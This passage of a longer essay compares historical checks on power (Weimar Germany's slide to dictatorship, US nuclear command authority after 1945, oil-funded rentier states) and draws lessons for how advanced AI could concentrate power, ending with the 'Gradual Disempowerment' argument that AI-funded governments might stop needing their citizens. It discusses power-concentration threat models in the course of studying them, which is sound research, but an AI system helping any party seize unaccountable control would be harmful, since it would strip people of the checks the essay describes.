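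Prussia challenged the decree in the court for constitutional disputes, which refused to suspend it and did not rule until 25 October. According to the legal journal Justice, the court found that Prussia had not broken its duties to the national government but had failed to guarantee public order. The president could therefore install a commissioner temporarily but could not permanently remove the Prussian government. Papen's commissioners continued working as before.

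Dyzenhaus thinks a clear ruling against Papen could have made a difference even then, because Papen and Hindenburg badly wanted to appear lawful. That may be too hopeful. The court had left the old ministers a few powers, including representing Prussia in the Reichsrat, the chamber of the states. Hindenburg took those powers away by another decree in February 1933 and faced no consequences.

German courts defended property against elected parliaments more vigorously than they defended an elected government against the president. The legal theorist Hermann Heller complained in 1930 that judges had "conquered" an "immense expansion in power". *Legal Counter Revolution* (Maier 2023) argues that they did so largely by treating property as an inalienable right, although the constitution gave parliament wide powers over it. In 1925, for instance, the supreme court blocked a state law that took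 a former duke's estates without compensation.

### From the Reichstag fire to the Enabling Act

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, as the constitution allowed, in a coalition where conservatives held most posts. Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag. On 27 February a Dutchman, Marinus van der Lubbe, set fire to the Reichstag building, and the government falsely claimed the fire was the start of a Communist uprising.

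The next day Hindenburg signed the *Reichstag Fire Decree* (translated by German History in Documents and Images). It suspended all seven rights "until further notice", so the police could arrest people, ban newspapers and confiscate property without the usual legal limits. It also let the national government take over any state that failed to keep order. Papen had needed a special decree to take over Prussia, but this one covered every state in advance. By the middle of March the Nazis controlled them all.

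Police arrested thousands of Communists and Social Democrats. Hindenburg could have refused to sign the decree, and the Reichstag could have annulled it, but the Reichstag was not in session. The Nazis still won only 43.9 per cent of the vote on 5 March and needed their conservative partners for a majority.

Hitler's next step was the Enabling Act of 23 March, which let the cabinet make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. Passing it required two-thirds of the Reichstag's members to be present and two-thirds of those present to vote for it. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*, the government kept all 81 Communists and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats away, many of them in detention. It also changed the Reichstag's rules so that members absent without an excuse counted as present, which prevented its opponents from blocking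 the vote with a boycott. Armed SA and SS men stood in the hall.

The Act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only Social Democrats voting against. The 444 votes were more than two-thirds of the Reichstag's 647 members, so the Act would have passed even if every missing member had come and voted no. The Catholic Centre Party supplied the decisive votes, about 70 of them, after Hitler made it promises. Without those votes, the Act would have had the support of about 57 per cent of the full house and could have passed only because so many opponents were missing, which would have made it much harder to present as lawful.

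The Reichsrat, which was meant to protect the states, also had to approve the Act. Its members represented state governments, which the Nazis had taken over during the previous weeks, and it approved the Act the same evening. This is a form of capture, because the Reichsrat kept its legal veto but the government had replaced the people who used it.

The text of the Act, in German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act*, protected the Reichstag and Reichsrat as institutions, left the president's powers alone and set the Act to expire after four years. But Hitler's cabinet abolished the Reichsrat in 1934 and merged the presidency with the chancellorship when Hindenburg died that summer. A Reichstag made up of Nazis renewed the Act in 1937. No judge challenged it, and most judges regarded Hitler's government as legitimate.

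Brecht points out that most officials supported the president in both 1920 and 1933. In 1920 they refused to work for Kapp, who had attacked the president's government. In 1933 the president had appointed Hitler chancellor, so the same obedience helped Hitler. Each step towards dictatorship also resembled something earlier governments had done, so people who might have resisted together had no obvious moment to begin. Rules that help people judge when to resist can also discourage them from resisting a takeover that appears to follow those rules.

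### Radio

German radio began in 1923, and by early 1933 about four million households had a licence. The state supervised the stations closely, and they carried little politics until the end of the 1920s, when the government introduced news that favoured it. In 1932 Papen's government removed the remaining private shareholders and put radio fully under state control.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, measured how political broadcasts affected the Nazi vote. They used the power and position of the transmitters and the shape of the land to estimate how strong the radio signal was in each area. They then compared places with strong and weak signals, allowing for other differences such as population and earlier voting. They used signal strength rather than radio ownership because owners tended to be richer and to live in towns,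 whereas a hill between a town and a transmitter weakens reception for reasons unrelated to politics. As a check, they looked at elections held before the political broadcasts began, when good reception should not have affected the Nazi vote, and found that it had not.

While the republic ran the radio stations, Nazi support grew more slowly where reception was good. After Hitler became chancellor, the stations began to broadcast his speeches. In less than five weeks, by the election of 5 March 1933, the broadcasts had cancelled the disadvantage that radio had caused the Nazis in those places since 1929. Violence and newspaper bans also affected the election, but they could explain this result only if they were worse where reception was good, even after Adena and colleagues adjusted for other differences between places.

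Radio later helped the Nazi Party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism, but backfired where there had been little.

Control of radio did not save the republic. The Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 37.3 per cent in July 1932, despite hostile radio news. But whoever takes over a state also gains its entire monopoly on a new technology, and Papen had consolidated the radio monopoly only months before Hitler took power. Private stations with many owners would have helped the republic less in 1930, but the Nazis would have needed longer to control them. The stations would probably not have held out for long, given how quickly the Nazis suppressed hostile newspapers.

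### Whose property the state took

The new government began by taking rights from particular groups. Under a law of 7 April 1933, it dismissed civil servants it considered politically unreliable, along with those who had even one Jewish grandparent. Hindenburg obtained exceptions for front-line veterans and for officials who had served since before the war, but these ended in 1935. The constitution's promise of equality before the law remained formally in force.

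Few colleagues objected to the dismissals, and some benefited from them. Hans Kelsen, a leading legal theorist and a Jew, was dean of law at Cologne. Carl Schmitt, who had defended Papen's takeover of Prussia in court, needed Kelsen's support to join the faculty and got it. Within months, according to Dyzenhaus, Schmitt took part in the manoeuvres that led to Kelsen's dismissal.

Expropriation followed a similar course. In May 1933 the SA occupied the trade unions' offices and the Nazis took over their funds, and laws that spring and summer let the state confiscate the property of Communists, Social Democrats and other "enemies". At first, Jewish owners lost their businesses mainly because boycotts and threats pushed them to sell for far less than the businesses were worth. About two-thirds of Jewish businesses had closed or changed hands by 1938. The state then ordered Jews to register any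 wealth above 5,000 marks. After the pogrom of November 1938 it used the register to collect a levy of a billion marks from them, and soon afterwards gave itself the power to force sales. From 1941 it automatically took whatever deported Jews had left behind.

Most other owners kept their property. The government sold its shares in several large banks that the republic had rescued during the Depression back to private investors, and courts continued to enforce ordinary contracts. Franz Neumann, a lawyer who fled Germany in 1933, thought that law itself had ceased to exist under the Nazis. *The Origins of the Fragility of Interwar Democracies* explains that Kelsen's theory implies instead that an autocracy changes the content of the law. Kelsen's description was probably closer to daily life for a non-Jewish shopkeeper who stayed out of politics.

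The Nazis chose their victims mostly by ancestry and politics, so a Protestant factory owner who kept quiet could be fairly sure he was not next. He could also buy a Jewish competitor's business cheaply. This counts against the claim, which some writers also make about a future with advanced AI, that owners will defend each other's property because each fears being next. For that fear to work as a defence, owners must be unable to tell where the taking will stop, and their fear must outweigh what they stand to gain from it.

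Even owners outside these groups were not completely safe. In 1933 the government forced the aircraft maker Hugo Junkers to hand over his patents and control of his companies. Fritz Thyssen, a steel magnate who had helped finance the Nazis, lost his property after he opposed the war in 1939 and fled. Neither case led other industrialists to resist. By the time they had reason to worry, the courts and parties that could have helped them were gone, and it was safer to cooperate.

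### Why the republic fell

Most historians explain the collapse by a mixture of causes. The Depression is the obvious one, since the Nazi vote grew along with unemployment, but the United States had mass unemployment in the same years and kept its constitution. Hitler also never won a majority in a free election, and his party lost two million votes in November 1932. It was still the largest party, but it was Hindenburg and his advisers who made him chancellor.

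Defeat in the First World War gave the republic's enemies a grievance and left many officers hostile to it. Defeat alone cannot explain why the republic collapsed when it did, because it survived its first five years, when the defeat was most recent.

The case for blaming elites who had never accepted democracy is stronger. These elites included the generals who would not fight Kapp, the judges who treated his supporters leniently, and Papen and his circle, who thought they could use Hitler. But Brecht found that most senior officials respected the democratic ministers they worked for.

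Others blame the constitution's design. *Justifying Injustice (2020)* points to Article 48 and to the lack of a constitutional court with clear powers to review laws. Yet the republic's first president, Friedrich Ebert, used Article 48 more than a hundred times, often to defend the republic. Dyzenhaus reports Brecht's later view that a constitution written amid unrest probably had to include emergency powers, and that the mistake was letting a president use them unchecked. Dyzenhaus argues that the flaws did not destroy the republic until opponents of parliamentary democracy exploited them, though he acknowledges that historians disagree. West Germany's 1949 constitution closed one gap by allowing parliament to remove a chancellor only if it elected a successor at the same time.

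The German case shows that a country can have universal suffrage, a property clause and busy courts and still lose all its checks on the government within a few months. It cannot show how much each cause contributed, because the causes all occurred together. It also cannot show that institutions fail in general, since the constitution was only 13 years old when Hitler took office and had been in crisis for much of that time.

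The Nazis' need for labour, taxes and soldiers did not protect people. By the late 1930s rearmament had ended unemployment, and employers were competing for workers, which pushed up some wages. But the unions stayed banned, and the government limited workers' freedom to change jobs. In 1920, by contrast, workers had unions that could stop the trains, and they and most officials agreed about whose orders were lawful.

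## Nuclear weapons: a new power under American law

The Weimar Republic fell without any great change in weapons. Twelve years later, the United States acquired the most powerful weapon yet made while its courts, elections and legislature were working. The technology also changed more suddenly in this case than in the other five.

### Measuring the jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It measures a jump by extending the earlier trend and working out how many more years that trend would have needed to reach the level the new invention reached at once (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). In 37 trends, it found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress in one step.

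AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by the weight of TNT that would have the same effect. A kilogram of gunpowder in about the year 800 was equivalent to half a kilogram of TNT. By 1942, a kilogram of the best chemical explosive was equivalent to about 1.8 kilograms, so explosive power per kilogram had doubled roughly every 620 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was equivalent to about 4,500 kilograms of TNT for each kilogram of its weight. That increase amounts to a little over 11 more doublings, which would have taken about 7,000 years at the old rate. Other ways of estimating the earlier trend still give more than 3,000 years.

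The bomb mattered because a single aircraft could now destroy a city. It was not clearly cheaper than TNT for the same explosive power. In 2014 dollars, an extra bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it equalled, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,400.

A large jump does not always bring power. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size by the same method, but it ran at a loss. The ten jumps are also little evidence of how common jumps are. The forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* points out that the researchers mostly studied technologies that somebody already suspected of having jumped.

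### The Atomic Energy Act

The army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. After the war, the army backed a bill that would have let the military keep much of the control. Scientists from the project campaigned against the bill, and Congress and eventually President Harry Truman rejected it, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on the website President and the Bomb. Truman signed a different bill, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946.

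The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the bombs, factories and research to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent, and the Commission could make bombs only with his approval, renewed at least once a year. A new Joint Committee of nine senators and nine representatives supervised the Commission, which had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". No party could hold more than five of either house's nine seats on the committee.

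The Act ended private ownership of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Owners received compensation and could sue if they thought the amount too low. The Act treated patents on nuclear weapons in the same way. It paid owners and applied to all of them, unlike the Stuart kings' seizures. Congress also expected civilian uses, and told the Commission to refuse or restrict any licence that might help to create a monopoly.

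Nuclear information became secret by default. "Restricted data" covered all information about making nuclear weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power, unless the Commission decided that publishing it was safe. Anyone who passed on such data in order to harm the United States could be executed.

Secrecy helped protect the American lead, but it made it harder for the public to check the government. Citizens had to rely largely on a committee of 18 members of Congress for oversight. The committee, which lasted until 1977, also encouraged the peaceful uses of atomic energy (*Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*), so it had an interest in the programme's success. Congress relaxed the ban on private nuclear plants in 1954. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device the year before, and *Atomic Energy Acts*, an encyclopedia article, explains that extreme secrecy then seemed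 less useful.

### The Baruch plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the United Nations, proposed putting atomic energy under international control. A new authority would own or manage every mine and factory that could contribute to a bomb, and would inspect and license less dangerous work. The permanent members of the Security Council would no longer be able to veto the punishment of countries that broke the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. The Atomic Energy Act allowed for such a plan, since any later treaty would override any conflicting parts of the Act.

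The Soviet Union replied that countries should ban the bomb and destroy their stocks before agreeing on inspections. It also refused to give up its veto. Baruch's plan would have required Soviet leaders to open their country to inspectors and abandon their bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check for a secret Soviet bomb. Neither side could make a credible commitment, because no court or army could enforce an agreement on both.

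Mistrust made this worse. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July, during the talks. Stalin was already building a bomb and might have rejected any plan that stopped him. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American proposal in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. By 1953, as Chesterman (2026) recounts in *Silicon Sovereigns*, President Dwight Eisenhower was instead proposing to share nuclear materials and knowledge with countries that promised not to seek the bomb.

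### How the decision came to rest with one person

The Atomic Energy Act regulated who could make and hold nuclear weapons, but it did not mention who could order their use. The bombing of Hiroshima had not settled that question either. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, drafted the order, and the secretary of war approved it. Groves later described Truman's decision as "one of noninterference".

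Truman took control of the atomic bomb on 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves had reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week, and the army's chief of staff replied that nobody should use it on Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

For the next few years Truman maintained control mainly by keeping the bombs away from the armed forces. In May 1948 the secretary of the army asked who had the authority to order an attack, and suggested that the military chiefs might do so on their own initiative. In September the National Security Council, which advises the president, answered in a paper called NSC-30 that the decision belonged to him. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from President and the Bomb, identifies NSC-30 as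 the first formal statement of the policy. In November 1950 the White House announced that "by law" only the president could authorise the use of the bomb, although no such law existed.

Truman reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president because he wanted to prevent a general from starting a nuclear war. Later presidents kept the rule, but its main justification changed. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) explains that the rule's defenders now value it because one person can order a strike quickly. If enemy missiles were on their way, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

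To order a strike, the president contacts a military command centre and proves his identity with a code. The centre then sends the launch crews a message of about 150 characters. Land-based missiles can launch within two minutes after the crews receive it, and nobody can recall them after launch. Five crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and only two need to turn their keys, so the other three could refuse without stopping the launch.

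### The law in 2026

No statute requires the president to consult anyone before ordering a nuclear attack. The government bases his authority on his constitutional role as commander-in-chief. Officers must refuse an unlawful order, such as one to kill civilians out of all proportion to the military purpose. But no officer has a formal veto, as IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* explains. Launch crews in underground bunkers would not know why the president gave the order, so any refusal would probably have to come from a few senior officers.

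Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have tried to change this since 2017. The latest version of their bill, from January 2025, would ban federal spending on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. It had 33 co-sponsors but had not received a hearing by early February 2026, according to Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*. A separate bill by Representative Scott Peters would require the secretary of defence to certify that an order for a first strike was valid and legal. Knight-Boyle objects that Congress might be unable to limit the president's command of the armed forces during a war, and that Peters's bill would in practice give an unelected official a veto over an elected president.

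The war with Iran made the question more urgent. On 7 April 2026 President Donald Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". He said on 15 October that he would not use nuclear weapons against Iran, but two weeks later more than 200 groups asked Congress to prevent him from doing so (Common Dreams, *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*). Some proposals are milder than Markey and Lieu's. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), suggests that the president should at least have to consult congressional leaders before a first strike, except in a declared war or to defeat an imminent nuclear attack.

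Markey and Lieu's bill relies on Congress's control over spending. But Congress has already paid for the missiles and their crews, so an American president has less need to ask it for money than William III had to ask Parliament. The bill would therefore work mainly by making an unauthorised first strike plainly illegal, which would give officers a clear reason to refuse. Sirota makes this case in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*.

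A president might still ignore the law. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the administration has refused to follow some of Congress's recent instructions on defence. Congress can respond by cutting funds, holding hearings or impeaching the president, but each takes much longer than launching a missile.

### How accountable is the president?

Critics argue that the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike amounts to unaccountable power inside a constitutional state. The president can order the deaths of millions without anyone else's consent, and the usual ways of correcting a mistake, such as voting the president out, come too late to undo a nuclear war.

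Defenders reply that the president needs other people to carry out the order. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once commanded American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received an order without any crisis to explain it would ask questions, and he could not imagine them simply obeying an illegal one. Greg Weaver, another former official, agreed that a president could not start a nuclear war on a whim. But he said there was little protection against a president who became erratic during a war, when it is easier to argue that a strike is lawful.

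Officials have sometimes tried to add their own check. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was worried by Richard Nixon's behaviour and told officers to come to him or the secretary of state if Nixon ordered a launch. General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, asked officers for a similar warning near the end of Trump's first term. Neither man had clear authority to stop a lawful order, and officers had no duty to follow these instructions if the president overruled them.

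Civilian control has achieved what Truman wanted. No general has started a nuclear war, and no president has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Elections give presidents a reason to avoid a war that voters would hate. Deterrence gives them a stronger reason when the enemy could strike back, but it offers little protection to a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. The critics are right about the law, since the restraint so far has come from presidents' own judgement, their fear of retaliation and the people around them.

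### Why the monopoly did not lead to domination

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Some Americans wanted to use this advantage while it lasted. The forum post *the abruptness of nuclear weapons* describes a proposal to bomb Moscow before the Soviet Union could build an arsenal. It quotes a remark usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

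One reason the government did not try this is that it had few bombs. By one rough count, cited by AI Impacts, the United States had built nine by the end of the 1946 tests and exploded five of them. Declassified government figures put the stockpile at only about 50 in 1948. That was enough to devastate several cities, but probably not to defeat the Soviet army, which could have advanced into western Europe in response.

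Conquest would also have required soldiers to occupy the country, and Americans wanted their soldiers home. In January 1946 thousands of troops overseas protested against delays in sending them back. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. The Manhattan Project had employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Most of them had little chance to object because they did not know what they were making, but the scientists knew, and used their standing to help defeat the army's bill.

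Spies inside the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union progress rapidly and end the monopoly before the American arsenal became large. This explains why the advantage did not last, but not why Truman made so little use of it in the first four years. His restraint probably mattered. In July 1948, while Soviet forces were blockading West Berlin, he again refused to give the bombs to the armed forces, saying that "this isn't a military weapon". He supplied the city by air instead. A president who shared von Neumann's view might have chosen differently, and no statute would have required him to ask Congress about using the bomb itself.

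At home, the law was a stronger check, partly because a president could not use the bomb to collect taxes, run a factory or otherwise govern. During the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June 1952, and he returned the mills the same day. He had sole authority over the world's largest nuclear arsenal, but he still needed the companies and their workers to make steel.

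### Which of these limits would apply to AI

AI has only a partial counterpart to the shortage of bombs. A developer can copy a trained model in minutes, although running many copies takes a lot of computing power. Rivals might catch up quickly, as the Soviet Union did, by stealing a model or making the same discoveries. But a developer whose AI speeds up its own research could extend its lead, whereas owning a bomb did little to help anyone invent a better one. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* identifies no obvious equivalent in AI to the leap from chemical to nuclear energy, so a lead might build up more gradually and give others time to respond.

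The need for soldiers and workers would carry over least, since AI could do much of their work. Restraint could carry over, but it would depend on who was in charge, which may be several people in competing companies.

Domestic AI law would start from a different position than nuclear law did in 1946. The government already owned the bomb then, and fissile material had few ordinary uses, so banning private ownership disrupted very little. Private firms develop AI, and Chesterman notes that by 2022 industry was releasing all but a handful of the most significant models. People also use AI for ordinary work, so a similar ban would be costly and unpopular. The frontier AI bills before Congress in 2026 would regulate private developers, not replace them. Wide use is also an advantage, because it gives many people and companies a stake in preventing any one owner from controlling AI.

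Chesterman raises the possibility of nationalisation, comparing it to Britain's takeover of the East India Company's territories and armies in 1858. Nationalisation would deal with the power of private firms, but the history of the bomb suggests it could concentrate power in the president. Congress put nuclear weapons under a civilian commission overseen by a congressional committee, yet within about two years a policy paper had left the decision to use them to the president alone. Truman still needed millions of people to run the country, but a president with sole control of advanced AI might need far fewer.

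## Oil states: governments that do not need their citizens' taxes

Rulers still depended on their citizens after the invention of the atomic bomb. Oil can remove much of that dependence, because a small workforce can pump enough oil to pay for an entire state. If past rulers followed the rules mainly because they needed their citizens, rulers with oil should have been freer to ignore those rules.

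### How a rentier state works

The classic account is *The Rentier State in the Arab World* by Beblawi (1987), an economist who later became prime minister of Egypt. It begins with the economic idea of rent, meaning income from owning something, such as land or a mine, rather than from work or risk. Every economy contains some rent. Beblawi called a state a rentier state if rent dominated its economy, the rent came from abroad, only a few people worked to produce it, and the government received most of it. A country that lives on foreign tourists does not qualify if much of its population works to serve them.

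The Arab oil states of the 1980s fitted this description closely. Oil supplied more than 90 per cent of government revenue but employed only 2 or 3 per cent of the labour force. Three decades later, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), the same share of workers produced perhaps 80 per cent of a government's income.

In most countries, a budget sets out who will pay and who will receive. Beblawi described an oil state's budget as a one-sided document, a promise to spend that requires almost no money from citizens. He argued that people who pay virtually no taxes are "far less demanding in terms of political participation".

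The money reached citizens in several ways. In the early 1950s Kuwait's ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, began buying land from prominent families for far more than its market value, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates later did the same. Governments also provided free or cheap schools and health care, and a job for almost any citizen who wanted one. Foreign companies had to sell through local agents, so the right to import a brand of car could make a family rich. Other citizens earned money by lending their names to foreigners who could not legally run a business.

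These arrangements reversed the usual relationship between a state and its taxpayers. An English landowner in 1690 could threaten to withhold money from the king, but a Kuwaiti car importer had no comparable threat. The government could ruin him by changing a licence.

The Emirati academic Abdulkhaleq Abdulla calls the Gulf economies "post-oil and post-rentier", but the Belfer Center (2026), which cites him, considers a productive economy in the region "a distant dream". Saudi Arabia introduced a sales tax in 2018 and tripled it to 15 per cent in 2020, without giving its citizens an elected legislature in return. Taxes evidently do not bring representation unless taxpayers also have some way to refuse to pay them.

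### Norway and Kuwait

When Norway found a large oilfield in 1969, it already had a constitution (since 1814), a government answerable to parliament (since 1884) and votes for both men and women (since 1913). It also had independent courts, an experienced civil service and a population used to paying high taxes.

The Norwegian state takes most of the profit from the country's oil. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent, owns shares in many fields and holds two-thirds of the largest company, Equinor. Its net income from oil goes into a fund that parliament created in 1990, now called the Government Pension Fund Global. The fund invests only abroad, which keeps the money from flooding the domestic economy and stops politicians from using it to buy Norwegian companies. The fund was worth about 20 trillion kroner (roughly $2 trillion) in late 2025, or about 3.6 million kroner for each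 inhabitant.

By law, money can leave the fund only through the government's budget, and only if parliament votes for the transfer. The finance ministry sets the investment rules and reports to parliament every year. The central bank manages the investments, under a supervisory council that parliament appoints.

Under a separate rule, governments since 2001 have aimed to spend, on average, only the fund's expected return after inflation. They first estimated this return at 4 per cent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017. On a fund of 20 trillion kroner, 3 per cent is 600 billion a year. Governments may spend more in a downturn, as they did during the pandemic, and should spend less in good years. The rule is a political guideline that any parliamentary majority could drop. It has lasted because the main parties keep to it and expect each other to do so.

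Transfers from Norway's oil fund pay for about a quarter of the government's budget, and taxes pay for most of the rest. The government spends only a small part of the country's oil wealth each year. The spending rule was meant to protect future generations, but it also keeps the government dependent on taxpayers. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive a huge outside income while it still relies on taxes, but not what would happen if it stopped needing them.

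Kuwait also has a large investment fund, started in 1953, nearly four decades before Norway's, so having a fund cannot explain the difference between the two countries. Before oil, Kuwait's ruling family relied on money from pearl merchants, and in 1938 the merchants forced the ruler to accept an elected council. He dissolved it within months. Oil exports began in 1946 and made the ruling family much less dependent on the merchants' money.

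Kuwait's 1962 constitution created an elected National Assembly that could question ministers and became the most assertive parliament in the Gulf. Emirs suspended it in 1976 and 1986. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the exiled ruling family needed its citizens' support and promised to restore the Assembly, and Kuwaitis elected a new one in 1992. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Like Charles I, Kuwait's rulers accepted a parliament when they needed support and could close it once they no longer did.

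Norway and Kuwait differ in many ways besides their institutions and taxes, so comparing only these two cannot settle the question. Researchers have compared many more countries.

### Growth and the quality of institutions

Countries rich in natural resources have often grown more slowly than others, a pattern economists call the resource curse. *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, by Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, explains why it affects some countries and not others. In their model, people with business skills can either produce goods or become "grabbers", who spend their time capturing resource income through corruption or political influence. Good institutions make grabbing less profitable.

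Suppose that *λ* is the share of resource income a producer receives compared with a grabber. At 0 the grabbers take everything, and at 1 grabbing brings no advantage. If *R* is the country's resource income and *P* is the total profit its businesspeople would make if they all produced, everyone produces as long as *λ* is at least

*R* ÷ (*R* + *P*).

If *P* is 100 and *R* is 25, the threshold is 0.2. If new discoveries raise *R* to 100, the threshold rises to 0.5. A country with *λ* at 0.3 is above the first threshold but below the second, so the larger income would draw some of its producers into grabbing. Producers are also each other's customers, so each one who leaves reduces the profits of those who remain, and more of them leave. The country can end up poorer than it would have been without the discovery. The model implies that institutions strong enough for normal times may be too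 weak when resource income rises suddenly.

To test this, Mehlum and colleagues compared growth in 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They measured resources by raw-material exports as a share of national income in 1970. Their index of institutions ran from 0 to 1 and averaged five ratings: the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, the risk of expropriation and the risk that a government would break its contracts. They also allowed for starting income, investment and openness to trade. The estimated effect of resources on yearly growth was

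−14.34 + 15.40 × the institutional index.

At an index of 0.5 this comes to −6.64. A country whose raw-material exports were 20 per cent of national income would then grow about 0.66 percentage points a year more slowly than a similar country where they were 10 per cent. After 25 years, its income would be about 15 per cent lower than the other country's. The effect shrinks as institutions improve and reaches zero at an index of 0.93. Fifteen of the 87 countries were above that level, including Norway, Australia, Canada and the United States.

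The figure of 0.93 is less precise than it looks, because so few countries were above it that a few could have shifted it. When Mehlum and colleagues left out African countries, the link between institutions and the curse weakened and fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. When they counted only minerals, the link became stronger, and by the same calculation the curse disappeared at about 0.6.

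The study also measures growth, not self-government. It counts Gabon among the resource-rich countries with better institutions, although Gabon was a one-party state for most of the period. An autocrat can protect investors' contracts and still refuse to hold elections.

### Oil and democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Oil exporters were more authoritarian than other countries, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. So were exporters of other minerals, but not exporters of farm products. Ross tested three explanations: that governments with oil can keep taxes low and hand out favours, that they can afford stronger security forces, and that their countries can grow rich without the social changes, such as wider education and more skilled work, that usually encourage democracy.

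One weakness of the comparison is that Saudi Arabia's earlier history might have made it authoritarian even without oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their oil income grew. Among 53 countries that relied heavily on resources, greater resource income seemed to go with less democracy in only eight. It went with more democracy in 19, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26.

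*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and agreed with Haber and Menaldo about the years before the 1970s. Few countries then produced much oil, and in the poorer ones foreign companies kept most of the profits. In the 1970s governments took over the companies' assets or forced them to accept new terms. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. From about 1980, countries without much oil were more than twice as likely to become democracies as countries producing at least $100 of oil per person each year, and five times as likely as those producing at least $500.

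Andersen and Ross also found a flaw in comparing each country with its own past. Many oil states became slightly more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more. Oil seems to have slowed democratization in the countries that produced it while dictatorships fell elsewhere.

This is good evidence that the damage comes from a government's control of the income rather than from oil in the ground, but weaker evidence of how large the damage is. Andersen and Ross estimated that when oil income rises by about $2,600 per person, a country's democracy score falls over five years by 1 point out of 100, assuming the change in the oil industry took effect in 1980, or by 4.7 points, assuming it took effect in 1984. They acknowledged that they could not prove that the takeovers were the cause. The political scientist Lall later supported their main result after correcting for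 gaps in the data that could have distorted it.

Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries through at least ten years of falling oil production. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic than before. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points compared with the overall trend, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. A government losing its oil income has to find money elsewhere, most obviously by taxing its citizens. Income from AI would be less likely to run out, so people could not count on a similar gain in democracy.

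Andersen and Ross report that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on countries that are already democracies. Similarly, Masi (2024) found that income from oil and minerals weakens a government's ability to collect other taxes, except where institutions limit the executive's power. This evidence matters for the argument about AI because it suggests that a country with good institutions when the money arrives has a fair chance of keeping them.

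Venezuela is an exception. It had held competitive elections since 1958, and it nationalised its oil in 1976. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998 and began to concentrate power. In December 2002 managers and workers at the state oil company went on strike to force him out, and production collapsed. A few tens of thousands of people had cut off most of the government's income. But Chávez held on, dismissed some 18,000 of them and replaced them with loyal staff. This gave him direct control of the oil money, which helped him and his successor dismantle the remaining checks on their power.

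### Governments funded by AI

Several writers think advanced AI could put every government in the position of an oil state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It argues that governments serve people partly because of explicit controls such as voting, and partly because governments need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. States that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for people may matter more than explicit control, and that it is overlooked because no society has ever been without it.

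If AI systems did most of the work, most tax would come from the profits they made. A government would then lose little by neglecting its people's education or health, and would risk less by restricting their freedoms. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each government would have reason to adopt AI to avoid falling behind countries that already had. Elections might continue but have less and less influence over what the government did.

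Kulveit and colleagues argue that the usual answer, taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, would solve an economic problem but create a political one. People who live on payments from the state can no longer put pressure on it by threatening to withhold taxes, and it can threaten to cut off their income. They would be in much the same position as the Kuwaiti car importer.

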